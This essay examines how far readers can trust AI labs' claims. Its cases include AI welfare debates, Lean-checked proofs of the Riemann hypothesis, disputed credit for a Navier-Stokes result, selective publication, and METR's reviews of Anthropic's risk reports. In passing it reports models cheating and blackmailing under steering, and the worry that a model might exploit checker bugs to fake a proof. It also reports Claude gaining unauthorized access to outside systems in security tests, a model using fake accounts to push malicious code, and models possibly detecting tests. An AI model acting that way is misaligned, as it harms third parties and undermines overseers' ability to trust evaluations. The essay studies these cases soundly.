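The Lawfare article accepts this caution and uses it to argue against the policy. "Claude" can mean the trained model, which continues to exist whatever its users do, or a single running instance, which lasts only as long as a conversation. If the instance is what matters morally, then an instance that ends a conversation ends its own life, and Anthropic has accidentally given it that choice. The objection works only if instances, and not the model, are the possible subjects of welfare, and so far no experiment can determine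 which of the two is.

The writer Erik Hoel rejected the policy for a different reason, arguing that it relies on believing that chatbots are conscious and trusting their reports about themselves. *Claude, Consciousness, and Exit Rights* agreed with Hoel about consciousness but still tentatively supported the feature. So the philosophers who welcomed Anthropic's work were judging a precaution with little downside, and not necessarily deferring to the company on a factual question. Expertise in building models is only modestly relevant to that judgment.

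Critics have mainly distrusted the evidence. *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle* compares interviewing Claude about its welfare to a pastry chef "asking the croissant he baked if it's flaky". Developers train a model to prefer some kinds of answers, so its answers about itself may reflect that training. This objection is a stronger form of Google's objection to Lemoine, because training can influence every conversation, while his questions could influence only one at a time.

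The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has an eight-page welfare assessment, which found among other things that the model raised concerns about its lack of memory. *Anthropic is taking AI welfare seriously* argues that there are serious problems in interpreting such tests. One test looked for signs of a negative self-image, and the example given is Claude apologizing for being inconsistent. An assistant trained to be polite might write that apology without having any self-image. The post also considers a commercial motive, since treating the model as if the company cares about it may improve interactions with users.

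Company statements about consciousness draw responses from outside philosophy. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told *The New York Times* that nobody knows whether the models are conscious, "but we're open to the idea that it could be". The law firm Akerman took no position on whether he was right, but advised businesses to consider what would happen if their customers or regulators decided that an AI system was conscious. Anthropic takes a similar position to Amodei's in Claude's constitution, which sets out how the company wants the model to behave. *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude’s Constitution* reports that the company wants neither to overstate the chance that Claude has moral status nor to dismiss it.

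Anthropic's statement that it does not know whether its models are sentient has been received more respectfully than Lemoine's claim that a model was sentient. Company backing may be one reason, but Anthropic's claim is also much weaker and so easier to accept. Models had also improved a great deal between the two claims, and the report with Chalmers had made the subject more respectable. Isolating the effect of company backing would require an employee and a company to make the same claim about the same model.

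Outside researchers can test some of Anthropic's work in this area. *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI*, a digest of news on digital minds, reports that Anthropic researchers found 171 patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions and influence its behavior. When they strengthened a pattern for desperation, the model cheated on tasks and resorted to blackmail more often. Other researchers could look for similar patterns in an open model and check whether changing them has the same effect. A positive result would show that the patterns affect behavior, but not that the model feels desperate. The digest also quotes the philosopher Jeff Sebo, who thinks current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious and expects the idea to become more plausible over time.

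## Company results that outsiders can check

Mathematicians can check a proof for mistakes no matter who wrote it, whereas researchers have no agreed test for whether Claude can introspect. In 2026 AI labs released proofs of several famous open problems, and outsiders checked the proof of the most famous one by computer within about a day. The labs' names mattered less to the reception of these proofs than in disputes over machine minds, though they still affected who got attention and credit.

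### What "checked in Lean" means

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI models write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks each proof and accepts it only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

A proof can pass this test and still prove the wrong thing. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a botched version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

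for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

The statement that no natural numbers satisfy a³ + b³ = c³ is false in Lean, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would therefore reject any proof of it. A mistake that made a statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean could accept a proof of it. Someone therefore has to read the statement even if nobody reads the proof, and for some theorems that means reading thousands of lines of definitions.

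Readers who see a lab's name next to a link to Lean code may assume that more has been checked than actually has. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Buzzard reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more than that. A sign error led to the retraction of three other papers, none of which came with Lean code.

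### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. In the form that Lean checked, it says that

if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The even negative numbers are zeros that mathematicians already understood, and at s = 1 the function has no ordinary value.

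On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so he released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a paper. People claim to have proved the hypothesis every year, and almost all of them are wrong. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gave two reasons why this claim was different: Alpöge was a serious number theorist, and a computer could check the code. Alpöge's reputation, and perhaps Anthropic's, probably helped persuade people to spend a weekend on the claim.

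But reputation was not enough for acceptance. On the day of the announcement, Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, still wrote of what would follow "should Alpöge's proof be confirmed". Confirmation came the next day in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, which human experts vet. The communities certified four things, following questions that Buzzard had published nine days earlier:

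1. The statement is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in number theory had examined it.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people had found for themselves.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, by different programmers and in different languages, accepted it.

The fourth point needed several checkers because a kernel can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried a model might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen a model do this unprompted, but had just written con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept false proofs. This greatly lowers the risk, because a false proof would have had to get past both con-leche and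 the kernels other people wrote.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran a separate check on the university's computers, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files, listed the assumptions behind the theorems, replayed every file through Lean's kernel, and ran a second, independently written kernel on the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on. All four steps finished without errors. The list of assumptions would show whether the code had assumed a hard step instead of proving it, and it contained only Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein also confirmed a version of about 76,000 lines that Anthropic staff and Claude posted on November 25.

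Rubinstein used Anthropic's Claude Code to run the first check, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT also used it. The company's product therefore helped to examine the company's own claim, which would be a problem if the two mathematicians' reports were the only evidence. But the verdicts came from the kernels, and both men published what others need to repeat the work. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the fastest check takes under four minutes on a machine with 64 processor threads and about 50 gigabytes of memory.

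Some outsiders don't have a computer powerful enough to check a company's proof. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at an earlier proof, 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, and Buzzard declined to vouch for the code until Anthropic lent a bigger machine. A critic Anthropic did not want to help would have had to find the hardware elsewhere.

A human-written proof, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, appeared on the same day, and readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Masullo did not have an AI lab's name or a Lean proof. The reported problems explain why his draft was received differently, even if the name made no difference.

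### Accepting a proof without agreeing on what it means

Lean checks only whether a proof is correct. Mathematicians also want to know why the hypothesis is true, and 17 million lines of code are little help with that. Rubinstein has started a guide for human readers. By November 22 it had reached 265 pages but still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. In Torres's digest, Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine* predicted that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it.

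People who accept the proof also disagree about what it means for AI. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the result amazing but stresses that Alpöge guided Claude for months, and denies that the result shows general intelligence has arrived. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, calling the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary" for dangerous AI. Yudkowsky reasons that methods that work here should work on anything one can test, including the improvement of AI itself.

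Part of this disagreement is about how much of the work Claude did. Readers can't tell from the code, so they depend on Alpöge and Anthropic, whose interests differ somewhat. Anthropic gains if Claude looks capable, while a mathematician might like some of the credit. The company also had some say over the announcement. Torres notes that Alpöge described the announcement's timing as "subject to a constraint to respect" and had discussed this with Anthropic's leadership.

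Experts can also assess a correct result accurately and still leave readers with a poor idea of what comes next. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased Claude had proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's zeros obey the Riemann hypothesis, up from 41.6%. Scientific American quoted the number theorist James Maynard, who saw no path from such approaches to the hypothesis itself and pointed out that even a proof for 100% of the zeros would not be enough, because infinitely many exceptions could remain. Perfect squares show how this can happen. Only 1,000 of the first million whole numbers are squares, and the share keeps shrinking toward zero, so in the limit 100% of whole numbers are not squares, even though there are infinitely many squares. Maynard was talking about particular methods, so the full proof three months later need not contradict him, but a reader who took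 his remark as a forecast would have been badly wrong.

### A settled proof and a dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down, or "blow up", in finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had proved that it can. In the proof, a smooth outside force drives a fluid that starts at rest.

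OpenAI told reporters about its Navier-Stokes result on a press call. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, contrasted this with two mathematicians who had published related proofs that a computer could check. For a few hours, outsiders had only the company's reputation to go on. OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean version later that day, and the mathematics is no longer in question.

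The two mathematicians were Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University. They had worked for nearly a year on closely related problems, building on a research program that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa began. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, which held their unpublished drafts. Their breakthrough came on August 15, according to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI says it started work on September 1, after hearing rumors that two of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and that its agents had a proof about 88 hours later.

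Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on the pair's Codex sessions and says he got no answer. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before it was public, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). It could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It recognized their priority on the related Euler equations and said it would not claim the prize. Live Science reported later in September that OpenAI had also ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts of the preceding two months. That period includes the August breakthrough but not most of the pair's year of work.

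No evidence shows that the pair's drafts contributed to OpenAI's proof. But Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* that outsiders can examine a proof much more easily than they can find out where a closed model got its ideas. Only OpenAI has the training records, so anyone assigning credit has to decide how far to believe OpenAI about its own conduct.

In Willison's summary of Buckmaster's account, OpenAI offered to let Buckmaster write the paper on its result but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author, because Alpöge worked for a competitor. If that is accurate, Alpöge's affiliation nearly decided who would sign the paper, though it had no bearing on whether the theorem was true. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge and Buckmaster released a stronger result on November 20, the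 same day as the Riemann announcement, in which the fluid blows up without any outside force.

### From a checked theorem to a security judgment

Ten days later Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which protects secrets using problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Governments are adopting it because they expect it to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results, and Lean had checked the proofs. *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), from the news site The Record, explains that three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems and one describes a new attack.

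The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. For a problem of size n, this means a number of steps such as

2^(c × (log₂ n)²),

which grows far more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ. For a key of a given size, though, the constant c matters enormously. If n is 1,024, then log₂ n is 10 and the formula gives 2^(100c). With c = 1 that is 2¹⁰⁰ steps, but with c = 10 it is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, hardly better than the exponential 2¹⁰²⁴. (These constants are invented.) The theorem may also cover a different problem from the one that protects a real system. A correct proof of a fast attack can therefore leave a bank's encryption as safe as it was.

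A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main American lattice cryptography standards. The panel expected the attack to improve but still advised organizations to continue moving to the new systems. NIST, the US agency that sets the standards, said on December 3 that it remained confident in them. Lean could settle whether the theorem holds, but a bank's security officer who can't follow the mathematics has to trust the panel and NIST on whether it matters. Neither is part of Anthropic, which makes their judgment more credible, though NIST was assessing standards it had chosen itself.

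### Google's chip placement

Engineering results can rarely be checked as decisively as a Lean proof. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google, *Nature*, 2021) described a program that arranges the large components of a computer chip. The program learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) from a score based on rough estimates of wire length and crowding. The paper reported that the program produced layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers in under six hours, and that Google had used it for its own AI chips.

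Other researchers could not simply rerun Google's work, because its chip designs were private and the code it released in 2022 left out some parts. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the missing parts and tested the method on public designs. Simulated annealing, an older technique that tries random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help, generally did better than Google's method, as did a commercial program. A team inside Google had reached a similar conclusion about simulated annealing in 2022. Google declined to publish the team's paper and fired Satrajit Chatterjee, who had led the work.

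The reviewers who assessed the original paper for *Nature* had no more access to Google's chips than other outsiders did. In September 2023 the journal told readers in a note that critics had questioned the paper's performance claims. Kahng withdrew the admiring commentary he had written for *Nature* in 2021. In 2024 the journal published an addendum in which Google's researchers gave more detail about the method without changing the paper's main claims.

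Google's full reply, *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), argued that the San Diego team had not run the method as published. It said the team had skipped pretraining, in which the program first trains on other chips, used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience and half as many graphics chips, stopped training too early, and tested older kinds of chip. These are serious objections, because a learning method will perform badly with too little training. But Google did not release a pretrained model until September 2024, so in 2023 the critics could not have used the one that Google had trained on its private designs.

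Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Igor Markov, who criticized the paper at length in *Communications of the ACM* in 2024, works for Synopsys, which sells chip design software. Google points to several generations of its own chips as evidence that the method works. Those chips show that its layouts are good enough to manufacture, but not that they are better than what a good engineer or a commercial program would have produced for the same chip. Google holds the designs needed for that comparison. Both sides could run their methods on the same modern, public chip, using an amount of computing agreed in advance. Without such a test, readers have to choose between a company with working chips and private data, and critics who published their scripts but may not have tested the method fairly.

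## How much weight a company's claim deserves, and what would raise it

Most people who read about Google's chip program can't tell whether its critics trained it for long enough, so they can only judge the critics and the company. Goldman listed his five kinds of evidence (argument, agreement, credentials, interests and track record) for readers in this position. For an AI lab, the five often conflict.

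### Goldman's tests, applied to an AI lab

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only specialists can check it and exoteric if anyone can. Nearly every step in a lab's technical argument is esoteric, so a novice has to judge by how the debate unfolds. If one side rebuts every objection and the other has no replies, the best explanation may be that the first side knows more. Goldman gives less weight to quick, smooth answers because coaching can produce them. A press office can also produce them. The Apple team gave a better sign of expertise when it conceded Lawsen's point about the impossible puzzles and answered his point about output limits with data.

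This test works badly when critics lack access. Outsiders who can't examine Claude's internal activity will have fewer specific objections to Lindsey's introspection experiment, and the paper may look unrefuted partly for that reason.

A second expert's agreement adds weight to a claim if that expert might have caught the first one's mistake. According to Goldman, the second expert could do so by running a separate experiment or by checking the first expert's reasoning for flaws. A reporter who rewrites a press release does neither. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe, includes Claude's own review of the assessment. Claude may well catch errors, but Anthropic trained it, so its agreement adds little.

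For Goldman, a few independent experts can outweigh a larger group who follow one another. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea, but argues that opinions can sometimes add weight even when they aren't independent. The opinion of a physicist who believes whatever a certain colleague says might add weight if the physicist chose that colleague after years of seeing who turned out to be right. Technology reporters might similarly have learned which labs to trust, but they seem more likely to repeat an announcement because of deadlines.

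Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since whoever awards a degree or a job vouches for the person's grasp of a field's methods and facts. A job at Google DeepMind is good evidence that someone can build models, but much weaker evidence that they can tell whether a model is conscious, because no field has agreed methods for that.

In discussing interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of company-sponsored ones. Nobody has comparable figures for AI labs' safety tests. If labs are similar, an unfavorable result, which a lab has a reason to withhold, deserves more trust than a favorable one. This makes Anthropic's report that Claude tried to blackmail someone in a test somewhat more credible, although an alarming result can also advertise a model's power.

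Many hard questions have so many possible answers that nobody could keep guessing right, so novices can infer from a track record of success that someone has special information and a method for using it. Anthropic's mathematicians and Claude have started such a record in number theory, which gives people good reason to expect their next proof to pass checking. But a method for finding proofs isn't a method for telling whether a model introspects. Goldman also extends trust from proven experts to people they have trained or vouched for. Sharing an employer with a proven expert is much weaker evidence of expertise, so a lab's proofs lend little support to its safety reports.

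*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic than Goldman. It argues for abandoning the problem because rating experts won't reliably lead a novice from doubt to a better justified judgment. This may be right for some contested claims about AI. A reader who can't decide between Anthropic and New York University on introspection can reasonably stay undecided.

### The arithmetic of selection

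A reader who suspects a lab of publishing selectively still has to decide how far to discount its results. Probability gives a rough answer, if we assume something about how the lab chooses what to publish. By Bayes' rule,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the reader's odds that a claim is true before seeing the study, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the published result if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

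Suppose a study detects a real effect 80% of the time, and finds one by mistake 5% of the time when there is none. A reader starts out 20% confident that the effect is real. A firm then runs one study, which finds the effect:

prior odds: 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25

likelihood ratio: 0.80 / 0.05 = 16

posterior odds: 0.25 × 16 = 4

belief: 4 / (1 + 4) = 80%.

Now suppose the firm may run five independent studies and report only a success. Readers will see a success unless all five studies fail:

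chance of a success if the effect is real: 1 − 0.20⁵ ≈ 0.9997

chance of a success if it isn't: 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.226

likelihood ratio: 0.9997 / 0.226 ≈ 4.4

posterior odds: 0.25 × 4.4 ≈ 1.1

belief: 1.1 / (1 + 1.1) ≈ 52%.

The paper could be identical in both cases, and every sentence in it could be true. The table shows how the evidence weakens as the firm gets more attempts.

| Studies the firm may run | Chance of a success if the effect is real | Chance of a success if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
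|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5% | 16 | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 10% | 9.8 | 71% |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 23% | 4.4 | 52% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 40% | 2.5 | 38% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 64% | 1.6 | 28% |

The same calculation applies to academics. If a professor runs five studies and publishes only the one that worked, the chance that the published result is true is also 52%. The chance is the same if five universities run one study each and only the successful team publishes, even though nobody meant to mislead anyone. A company may have a stronger motive to select, and its claims are harder to correct when no one else has the model, whereas a rival can usually repeat an ordinary academic study.

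The figures depend on the five studies being independent. Five analyses of the same data would tend to go wrong together, giving the firm fewer chances of a lucky result. But many AI experiments take little effort to run, and a team might try dozens of prompts before choosing one to report.

### How a field can go wrong when every study is honest

Selection can also happen outside the company. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) models the process already described for social media research, in which a company funds honest scientists whose methods happen to favor its product. The funding lets these scientists produce more, and a system that rewards productivity gives them more influence over the field.

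Their historical example is drugs for irregular heartbeat. Some researchers judged these drugs by whether they suppressed the irregular beats, and several of the drugs did. In 1989 a large trial that counted deaths found that patients on two of the drugs died more often than those on placebo.

The effect can outlast the funding. In the earlier invented example of ten teams studying a social media platform, company money reduced the share of papers reporting harm from 40% to 30%, because teams running short experiments wrote 15 of the 20 papers. Suppose the next generation of researchers adopts methods in proportion to those papers, so that 75% run short experiments, and the company then stops paying. With short experiments finding harm one time in five and long studies three times in five, the share is

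0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 30%.

The field would stay at 30% without any company money, and a search for current funding would find nothing.

Drawing on the tobacco industry's history, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2020) modeled a different tactic, selective sharing of results, in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*. In their simulations, scientists compare two options and share all their results with each other. Policymakers hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on only the results that suit an industry. In one version, the propagandist does no research and only circulates real studies by independent scientists. The policymakers can become confident in the wrong conclusion while the scientists reach the right one.

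This works best when studies are small, because small studies are more often wrong by chance. Suppose a new treatment works for 60% of patients and the old one is known to work for 50%. The chance that the new treatment will work for fewer than half the patients in a study is about 17% with 10 patients, but only about 2% with 100. If scientists divide 1,000 patients among 100 small studies, the propagandist can expect to have about 17 misleading results to circulate. If they run 10 large studies instead, there will probably be none.

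Disclosing who paid for each study wouldn't stop this tactic, because independent scientists wrote every paper. A legislator who receives a folder of studies from an AI company would do better to ask who chose them, or to look for a review that covers the whole subject. Both models are simulations, so they show that such influence is possible but not how often it happens.

### When a discount goes too far

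Discounting a claim because of its source can also lead readers to dismiss good evidence. If a firm ran only one study and a reader assumes it could have run five, the reader ends up 52% confident in the claim when the evidence justified 80%. The American doctors who marked down rigorous company-funded trials may have made this mistake. A heavy discount does the most harm when no other source exists, as with records of how people use Claude.

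Blanket suspicion may also weaken a company's reason to do careful work. If readers discount all its studies by the same amount, it gains little from paying for a better one.

The calculation suggests a more moderate response. Readers who can't tell whether a firm had one attempt or five, and think the two equally likely, can average the chances of seeing a success:

likelihood ratio: (0.80 + 0.9997) / (0.05 + 0.226) ≈ 6.5.

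This raises a reader's belief from 20% to about 62%. The discount then reflects what readers don't know about the studies, and they should drop it once they learn there was only one study. They should also apply it to a university team that might have selected its results.

Readers don't need to discount a claim they can check directly. The number of failed attempts behind Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't affect whether the proof is valid, because Lean's checkers would reject a false proof however many attempts came before it. In the formula, the chance of a false success on each attempt is close to zero, so the overall chance would stay small even after thousands of attempts.

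### Disclosure and registration

Disclosure alerts readers to a motive but doesn't show how many studies the company ran. Readers also seem to use it inconsistently, since in experiments some groups of doctors discounted company-funded research and others hardly did. The social media research shows that many authors don't disclose their ties to companies at all.

Registration addresses the missing number directly. Researchers publicly list a study before running it, along with the main outcome they will measure. If the firm had registered all five studies and only one had found the effect, a reader could calculate

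chance of exactly one success if the effect is real: 5 × 0.80 × 0.20⁴ = 0.0064

chance of exactly one success if it isn't: 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.204

likelihood ratio: 0.0064 / 0.204 ≈ 0.03.

The reader's belief would fall from 20% to under 1%, because the successful study and the four failures together are strong evidence against the claim. If the firm hides the failures, readers see only the successful study, which supports the claim.

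The best-known evidence on registration comes from heart research. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements, all with funding from a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, after a public registry had opened, only 2 (8%) did. Registration was strongly associated with the shift toward finding no benefit.

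This was a before-and-after comparison, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Ordinary heart care improved over the same decades, which made it harder for a new drug to show an additional benefit, and researchers may have tested the most promising drugs first. But the share of trials that used a placebo did not change, so a switch to tougher comparisons can't explain the drop. Company co-sponsorship was also unrelated to finding a benefit, so if researchers had been choosing favorable outcomes after seeing the data, publicly funded researchers had been doing it too.

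Registration would be easier to evade in AI than in medicine. An AI lab can try an experiment on its own model overnight and register it only if it works, whereas a drug company can't secretly run a trial with 8,000 patients before registering it. A registry would be most useful for expensive studies, studies of real users, and tests that a lab promises to run on every new model. In the last case, readers would notice a missing result.

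### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A lab can also let outsiders examine its evidence, including results it doesn't publish. The nonprofit METR has repeatedly reviewed the risk reports Anthropic writes about its own models.

In October 2026 METR published a review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) was low. The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher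 risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's reason for agreeing also matters. If a model is safe because it lacks certain abilities, the next model may gain them and not be safe. If it were safe because its training had reliably given it good aims, there would be more reason to expect its successors to be safe too. The review therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion about the July models but gives little support to a similar conclusion about later ones.

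The doubt about detection also limits how much the finding can reassure anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessment would report low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. The likelihood ratio is only 0.95 / 0.60 ≈ 1.6, so a reader who was 80% confident that the risk was low would become about 86% confident.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues state that they changed none of their conclusions during the company's check. Such a right can still make a reviewer more cautious, and if a company used its veto, outsiders might never learn that a review existed.

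In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people inside the company used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and question framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. So Anthropic was probably right, but its report did not establish the claim.

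### Access without the evidence

Anthropic later gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems, as Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public could not see it.

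Anthropic said it redacted material because rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. This is a legitimate concern, and METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. But METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers gain most from seeing evidence of this kind, because without it they can't tell whether they would have interpreted it as METR did.

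A true public statement can leave readers with a weaker impression than the private evidence would. Anthropic's public report in August put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". However, Anthropic also judged in the private version that its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

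In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low and also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Sharing records with an outsider can uncover problems before the outsider reads them. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that, while gathering material for METR, the company found a fourth incident in transcripts the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Without METR's request, both Anthropic and the public might have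 gone on believing there were only three incidents.

An outside body can also confirm what happened without accepting the company's explanation. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise, the model went beyond its instructions in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared alongside an independent report. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organizations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. The two organizations disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested. Improved training would be good news for users, but if the models detected the tests, the results would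 be weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

### Whether the reviewer is independent

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

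The last objection is hard to answer, since an evaluator who depends on a company's permission has a reason to stay on good terms with it. But METR has published findings that embarrassed Anthropic, so it isn't one of Goldman's blind followers. The social ties are a subtler problem because people who work in the same building may share assumptions about which risks matter, and an honest reviewer could then overlook the same danger the company missed.

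In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, calls for evaluators to publish as much of the evidence behind their verdicts as possible. Outside scientists would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but they could make the difficult judgments themselves. They could also see which evaluators do thorough work, which would make it harder for companies to pick friendly ones. Cotra thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague for anyone to verify, and she would rather have investigators produce new evidence than grade the companies' arguments.

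Cotra accepts that product secrecy will limit what evaluators can publish, and the November redactions show how severe this limit can be. A regulator with a legal right to the evidence would not need the company's consent to see it, but it would still need staff who understood the models, and many of those people have worked at the labs.

### Repeating the study

Replication can do more than a review, because a second team produces its own data. Take the reader whom the firm's selected success left at 52%, with odds of about 1.1. Now suppose an independent team runs one study of the same quality and commits to publishing the result either way:

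if it succeeds: 1.1 × (0.80 / 0.05) ≈ 17.7, or 95%

if it fails: 1.1 × (0.20 / 0.95) ≈ 0.23, or 19%.

The reader would learn far more from either result than from another success chosen by the firm. The commitment to publish is essential because without it the second team's failures can go unpublished too, as many failed attempts to repeat Schön's experiments did.

The second team must also test the same claim. Lederman and Mahowald found a limited form of introspection in open models, which makes it more plausible that language models in general can detect changes to their own activity, but they did not measure how often Claude does. To measure this, Anthropic would have to let outsiders alter Claude's activity themselves, on a fixed version of the model, with control trials and a scoring rule agreed in advance. Anthropic could do this without releasing the model by running the outsiders'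 code on its own machines and returning all the results. Even a successful replication would not settle the philosophical question of whether what Claude did counts as introspection.
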